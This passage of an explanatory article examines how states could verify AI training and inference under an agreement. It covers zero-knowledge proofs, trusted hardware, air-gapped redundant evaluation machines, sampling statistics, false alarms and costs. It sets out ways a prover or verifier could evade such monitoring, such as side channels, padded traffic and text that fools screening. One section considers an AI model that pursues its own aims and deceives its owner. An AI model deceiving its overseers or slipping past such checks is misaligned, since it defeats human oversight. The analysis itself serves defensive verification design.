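Their own proposal keeps the floating-point numbers. It splits each one into its sign, exponent and digits, and uses equations to check that the chip rounded correctly. Each multiplication followed by an addition takes about 90 equations, so a single matrix-product entry that sums 16,384 terms would need about 1.5 million.

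A circuit can also reveal the model's architecture, such as the type and size of its layers, because the equations follow the model's structure. Developers often keep this information secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead use one public checking program that reads a private description of the architecture. The verifier would see only a hash of the description but could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

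Errors in the circuit pose a different kind of risk. Suppose a value b must be either 0 or 1. The equation b · (b − 1) = 0 enforces this, because no other number satisfies it. If a programmer leaves out that equation, a cheating prover could set b to 7 and still produce a proof that passes every check.

Circuits for a public checking program contain no secrets, so both states can inspect them and invite others to look for errors. The verifier could also demand proofs from two independently written systems. This would take more computation but, unlike adding a second TEE, would not expose the prover's data to another machine.

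### The blueprint for training

In their June 2026 paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to verify the training of leading models. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and the architecture description. During training, it publishes hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers. Without the taps, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place.

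An auditor can then challenge any step. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and proves that the values match the published hashes and follow from one another. To save work, the proof checks only randomly chosen entries in each large matrix. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, a check of 4,605 entries misses all the wrong ones with a probability of at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry in a million is wrong, the same check has less than a 0.5 percent chance of finding it. The method is therefore much better at detecting a substantially different calculation than a very small change.

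The paper combines measurements with projections.

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable adds 1.6–8.2% | Measured with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips |
| Total extra cost of about 2–10% for a 405-billion-parameter model | Estimate |
| Final proof of about 200 kilobytes | Estimate |
| Deployable proof of concept in about 36 months | Estimate |
| Proof of the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, for a model with at least a million parameters | Not yet demonstrated |

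The last row is the greatest risk, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that failure there would force them to redesign the method. They presumably mean a proof in floating-point arithmetic, because VeriLoRA has already proved backward passes for larger models in fixed-point arithmetic.

The low overhead estimate also depends on how the developer divides the model among chips. Large training runs often split individual layers between chips, and the existing settings that make this communication repeatable reduce its speed by 64 to 89 percent. The blueprint proposes new software to avoid that loss. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. It is a plausible research plan, but the demonstrations so far don't fully support the word "possible" in its title.

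### Choosing between the three routes

| | Isolated, redundant machines | Trusted execution environment | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a party must trust | Its own machine, the optical parts and the enclosure | The chip maker, its keys and firmware, and whoever guards the hardware | The cryptography and the circuit; the verifier also needs network taps |
| Who handles plaintext | Machines of all three parties | One shared machine | Only the prover's machines |
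| What could leak | Secrets through side channels or verdicts | Secrets through side channels or physical attacks | The verdict and some facts about the model's size |
| Cost | Three clusters, shielding and guards | Less than 5% extra computation in the 2026 pilot | Minutes per pass for a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Flexibility | Any program both sides sign | Any program both sides approve, including partly hidden tests | Programs that convert into manageable circuits |
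| Readiness | Design only | On sale, and tried with real secrets | Shown for smaller models; training is a research plan |

TEEs are the most practical choice for companies that already trust the same chip makers. Their weakness for rival states is that one stolen key can both expose the data and invalidate the evidence about which program ran. Zero-knowledge proofs protect the prover best. Cankaya's *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes redundant recomputation as "plan A", which zero-knowledge proofs would replace if they become viable.

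States could use zero-knowledge proofs before they can cover whole workloads. The method of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs only about 1,500 equations to prove that a hash belongs to a committed list of up to a billion entries. A prover could use such a proof to show that its declared model is on the approved list without revealing which model it is. The evaluation environment would still have to replay the records to check that this model produced them and to judge what the customers were doing with it.

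## What the combined layers achieve and where they fail together

Until zero-knowledge proofs can cover whole workloads, an evaluation environment has to rely on its air gap, redundant machines and short verdicts. Most attacks encounter only some of these layers, and which ones depends on whether the attacker is a verifier who wants the prover's secrets or a prover who wants a false "compliant" verdict.

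### A verifier who wants the secrets

The verifier's machine reads the prover's records in plaintext during every audit, so a dishonest verifier only has to get the data out. The table covers the official output link, side channels and people. It splits the output link into four routes because each gets past different defences.

| Route out | What has to fail | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden changes in the light or timing of a verdict | The prover's gateway | Redundancy, short verdicts |
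| An altered verdict | The comparison with the prover's machine | Air gap |
| An approved program that encodes a secret in its verdicts | The prover's review of the program | Air gap, redundancy |
| Deliberate faults | The limit on faults | Air gap, redundancy |
| Radio, sound, power lines or magnetic fields | The enclosure, the added noise and the sensors | Redundancy, short verdicts |
| A person who carries data out | Guards and searches | Redundancy, short verdicts |

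Redundancy protects only against an altered verdict. If a bad program or a deliberate fault gets through, the leakage budget still limits how much information is lost, but it does not limit what leaves through a side channel or with a bribed guard. The prover's secrets therefore depend mainly on the air gap and the people who watch it.

Along a single route, a malicious verifier would have to penetrate multiple layers of defence, as Cankaya writes. A radio signal, for example, has to escape the enclosure and then reach a receiver beyond the guarded site. But the verifier can choose its route. Suppose the enclosure, the output controls and the guards each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the verifier needs all three to fail, the chance is one in a million, but if any one failure is enough, it is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent.

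### A prover who wants a false "compliant"

Suppose the prover has used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, and the verifier randomly selects the record of that use. The prover can make its own machine return a false answer, but to forge the verdict it must also take over the verifier's machine and the third party's, and make both return the same false answer.

The air gap stops the prover from steering the evaluation machines from outside, but an attack hidden in the record enters through a permitted link. Short verdicts don't help the verifier here, and they make forgery slightly easier because the prover has to produce only one of a few known messages instead of a convincing report. But Cankaya points out that a forged result would have to hold up in later zero-knowledge proofs.

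Misleading the approved screening program may be easier. All three machines then work correctly and return "compliant", so neither the air gap nor redundancy helps. The verifier depends on the program being good, or on a later one being better. If the prover can keep the workload out of the records altogether, none of the three layers applies.

### Weaknesses the layers share

Some people, devices and programs serve several layers at once, so one failure can weaken them together.

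| Shared element | What a dishonest verifier could gain | What a dishonest prover could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and guards | Someone who carries data out or overlooks a transmitter | Time alone with the other machines |
| Installers | A hidden part inside the enclosure | Changes to several machines before anyone seals them |
| Power supply | A path for signals | A way to disturb all the machines |
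| Device that feeds in the records | Another machine that reads the plaintext, if the verifier supplies it | A chance to withhold challenges, if the prover supplies it |
| Approved program | A leak that every machine reproduces | A blind spot that every machine shares |

The layers depend most on the inspectors. Cankaya's plan calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Inspectors also check random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals. A corrupted inspection team could therefore undermine the air gap, the links and the machines. Cankaya suggests that the prover require teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

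Installation has received less attention. Cankaya expects that an attacker may turn to the supply chain, the construction work or physical changes to the hardware, because a correctly installed system would be hard to break. Yet he leaves secure setup out of scope.

Shared installers, like shared software flaws, raise the chance of a forged verdict. If two machines each have an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, adding a 0.2 percent chance that one team alters both makes a forgery about 21 times as likely. Separate teams and separate batteries would make the machines more independent. The approved program can't be separated in the same way, because the machines have to apply the same rules to reach the same verdict.

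### What a small sample can prove

The verifier doesn't need to check every record to deter cheating. If a share p of all records breaks the rules and the environment checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the violation rate is 0.1 percent, the probability that 3,000 checks find at least one violation is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If all 3,000 come back clean, the verifier can therefore exclude a rate above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 300 clean checks, it could exclude only a rate above about 1 percent at the same confidence.

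The total number of records does not appear in the formula. Cankaya's reference case is a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. A daily sample of 3,000 is about one request in 5.7 million, and a fleet ten times as large would need no larger a sample. At that rate, the environment has 29 seconds for each record even if it processes them one at a time. This leaves room for slow replay and redundant machines in a cluster of a few racks, which also makes heavy physical protection affordable.

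This works only while the sample stays in the thousands. Cankaya also expects the whole system to screen millions of workloads a day. A single environment screening a million a day would have less than a tenth of a second for each, so it would need many machines working in parallel, or the parties would need many environments.

The same arithmetic helps zero-knowledge proofs. Cankaya calculates that 100 of the 200,000 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. A day with no violations found would rule out a violation rate above 0.028 percent. He estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times as large.

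### When sampling fails

Even if only 0.1 percent of the reference fleet's traffic breaks the rules, that is 17 million requests a day, easily enough for a covert influence campaign. Rarer violations are harder to find. If the prover makes 1,000 forbidden requests a day, 3,000 random checks a day have only about a 6 percent chance of sampling one in a year. A 95 percent chance of sampling one in a single day would require about 51 million checks. Random sampling is therefore suited to finding large-scale cheating but offers little protection against a single conversation about a biological weapon.

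The formula also assumes that the screening program catches every violation in the sample. If it misses half of them, p is effectively halved, and the chance of detection with 3,000 checks drops from 95 to 78 percent. Doubling the sample makes up for random misses, but it doesn't help if the prover knows how to write text that the program always misses.

One reader of the forum version objected that the design seems to give the prover control over the sampling protocol, the batching scheme, the fault budget and how workloads map to hashes. Cankaya's paper partly answers this objection, because the verifier chooses the challenges after the hashes have fixed the records, and the two sides would have to agree on a fixed scheme for grouping packets.

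The concern about mapping is more serious. Suppose the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover pads its traffic with harmless file transfers until customer requests make up a tenth of the hashes. A violation rate of 0.1 percent among requests becomes 0.01 percent among hashes, and the chance of detection falls to 26 percent. The verifier could use the prover's manifest to challenge only requests, but then the prover could label a forbidden exchange as a file transfer. Sampling each type of record separately and limiting bulk traffic would be safer.

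Sampling cannot catch computation that left no record. A prover might train a model inside the monitored servers and keep the results there, or smuggle them out past the taps. To detect this, Cankaya proposes resource accounting, in which the verifier simulates how much memory and processing the declared work should need and compares that with what the hardware produced. Another check requests random pieces of the data a server is supposed to hold. Reading the data from local memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching it from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. He knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell the two apart.

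*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that developers could probably work around existing prototypes for checking inference because those prototypes leave some slack. It suggests stronger measures, such as requiring proof that declared tasks account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation.

### A bug, a bit flip or cheating

When a check fails, someone has to find out why, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. Deterrence weakens if the prover can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement collapses if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. He cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

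Because the records stay fixed, the machines can repeat a failed check, and the pattern of results narrows down the cause.

| Cause | Same machine, second run | Other parties' machines |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in the environment | Failure disappears | No failure |
| Bug in one machine's software | Failure returns | No failure |
| Bit flip in the prover's server during the original run | Failure returns | Same failure |
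| False technical details from the prover | Failure returns | Same failure |
| Honest conversation that the approved inspector misjudges | Failure returns | Same failure |
| Forbidden conversation | Failure returns | Same failure |

Repetition resolves most faults inside the environment. It can't tell the last four causes apart, and these include both honest errors and cheating. Investigators can distinguish a failed replay from a failed screening, but in either case they still have to decide whether the prover acted in bad faith.

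### Hiding among false alarms

Two readers of the forum version argued that AI inspectors would make this problem much worse. Inspectors that judge conversations will also flag innocent ones, so an alarm no longer reliably means cheating, and a cheater could hide among the false alarms.

Suppose the environment checks 3,000 conversations a day for 100 days, or 300,000 in all. The prover uses one request in 10,000 for a forbidden purpose, so the checked conversations include about 30 violations. The inspector flags 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags one honest conversation in 1,000.

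- Real violations flagged: 30 × 0.9 = 27
- Honest conversations flagged: 299,970 × 0.001 ≈ 300

Only 27 of 327 alarms, about 8 percent, are real. The total is also weak evidence of cheating, because an honest prover would cause about 300 alarms on average, and chance alone would produce 327 or more in about 6 percent of such periods. After a year the excess would be clearer, but only if the verifier knew an honest prover's alarm rate very precisely, since a 9 percent error in that rate would be as large as the effect of the cheating.

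This problem is smaller for exact checks. Suppose the 30 violations used a model that is not on the approved list, and a comparison catches all of them and wrongly flags one record in a million. The verifier would see 30 real alarms and, on average, 0.3 false ones. The critics' argument therefore applies strongly to rules about how people use a model, but much less to rules about which model runs.

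Cankaya accepts that inspectors need a low false-alarm rate as well as a sufficient chance of detection. A second inspector could carry out the first stage of the staged investigation he proposes. If its mistakes were independent of the first inspector's, and it confirmed 90 percent of the real alarms but only 1 percent of the false ones, about 24 real alarms and 3 false ones would remain. But if the second inspector also misjudged half of the honest conversations that the first had misjudged, more than 150 false alarms would remain.

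One of the critics doubted that a procedure, or anything else anyone could build, would fix this. He argued that the false-alarm rate comes from the detector and so limits what any investigation can attribute, whoever runs it. This slightly overstates the problem, because people could settle many cases by reading the flagged conversations. But that would reduce secrecy, since 327 alarms in 100 days would mean that outsiders read about three conversations a day, nearly all of them innocent.

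Cankaya has not said how low the rate must be or who decides the cases that remain unclear. He plans to test the system for its typical errors, but measuring the honest error rate requires a period when the prover is known to be honest. A prover that planned to cheat later could send unusually ambiguous traffic during the tests to raise the accepted rate.

### A model that deterrence may not reach

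One forum reader pointed out that the threat model omits the case in which the prover follows the rules but its AI model pursues its own aims. The reader distinguished security, which protects a system from outside intrusion, from safety, which stops the system itself from breaking out.

Replay can't catch such a model, because the declared model really did produce the recorded output. All three machines agree, and only the screening program has a chance of detecting the harmful content. The threat of punishment may not deter the model either, since its goals may not depend on what happens after it is exposed.

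The threat still applies to the prover. If an agreement holds a state responsible for what its models do, the state has a reason to test and watch them, but that incentive gives no protection against a model that deceives its owner too. Cankaya lists as open the related problem of whether random checks could deter developers from training hidden malicious behaviour into a model, and which tests would find it.

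### Data centres outside the system

Neither Cankaya's overview nor *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the paper on network taps that he co-wrote, covers undeclared data centres. The reader who raised the problem concluded that the parties need, at a minimum, a chip-tracking method they both trust. Cankaya replied that the solutions are more political than technical.

Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, is meant to close this gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two states would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centres that both sides audit. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarise the plan, report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare.

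The remaining 1 percent could still matter. If a state had, for illustration, 10 million chips, 1 percent would be 100,000. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, those chips would reach 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in less than three hours. The evaluation environment can support limits on declared hardware, but other methods have to keep the number of hidden chips small.

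### What engineers have built and attacked

Nobody has built a complete evaluation environment, so nobody has attacked one. The engineering firm Amodo has graded progress on the parts of a system that checks AI work by recomputing it, and counted only four areas of work as active. *Fides*, an open-source software project, and Lucid Computing both report these grades.

| Part | What exists | Amodo's grade for related work |
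|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Measured attacks on air gaps; no combined defence | Physical security and audits: not on track |
| Cleaned output | NetWarden, which its designers tested on real hardware; a simulation of the Secure Gateway Device | Side-channel wardens: not on track |
| Redundant machines | Related prototypes, such as SAFER PATH; no three-party system | Security of recomputation servers: not on track |
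| Replay | Working software for inference | Algorithms: active; attacks by testers: not started |
| Memory wiping | Amodo's first tests | Uncertain |
| Reporting results | AI inspectors tested for accuracy | Verification reporting: not on track |

The pattern fits Lucid Computing's summary that algorithms have progressed well, but almost everything else needed for a deployed system has not. The weakest areas include those that protect the prover's secrets.

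Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical replay test, on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot will test whether capture and replay work together on real hardware. It will not settle whether exact replay is practical, because DiFR allows small differences.

*Fides* covers several parts in software. In its demonstration, a simulated device hides a training step among ordinary work. The verifier has about a 46 percent chance of detecting this in each round, and a more than 99.7 percent chance of detecting it at least once in ten rounds. The cryptography is real, but the activity it monitors is simulated, and the paper's check on the recomputation server does not protect against physical attack.

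Lucid Computing's testbed comes closest to a hostile trial. The company is installing its equipment on two servers with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs live workloads. The institute's testers write their own plan, which Lucid does not review in advance, and both sides have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. The testers will try to forge attestation reports and power readings, send data over covert channels and tamper with the hardware. Lucid's targets include estimating computation from power use to within 10 percent and fixing every serious vulnerability the testers find.

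The first configuration only loosely resembles Cankaya's evaluation environment. It relies on trusted execution environments and hardware measurements, and one device inside the cluster compares the evidence. It can teach engineers a lot about tampering and side channels, but it won't test three rival machines that check one another. Lucid plans to add recomputation later. It says the system is not fit for a treaty and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A will be ready in one to two years, whereas Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months.

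### What the system might cost

Published cost estimates cover only parts of the system. Cankaya estimates that network taps on a data centre's outer connection would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost, and taps on its internal networks about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware under Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars. None of these estimates includes a separate figure for the evaluation environment.

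For a data centre with 1,000 racks at MIRI's assumed $4 million each, the combined layers would add up to roughly 1.1 percent to the cost, close to the 1 percent that Cankaya considers ideal. Outer taps would add 0.01 percent, shielding for the prover's servers up to 0.5 percent, and three racks for the environment 0.3 percent. Protecting those three racks would add another 0.3 percent if it cost as much as the racks themselves. The estimate excludes guards, software, stored records and any slowdown of the monitored work.

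The environment costs about the same however small the data centre is. For a site with 50 racks, the same $24 million would be 12 percent of the hardware's value, above the 10 percent that Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept. Smaller sites would probably have to share an environment, and their confidential records would then have to leave the building.
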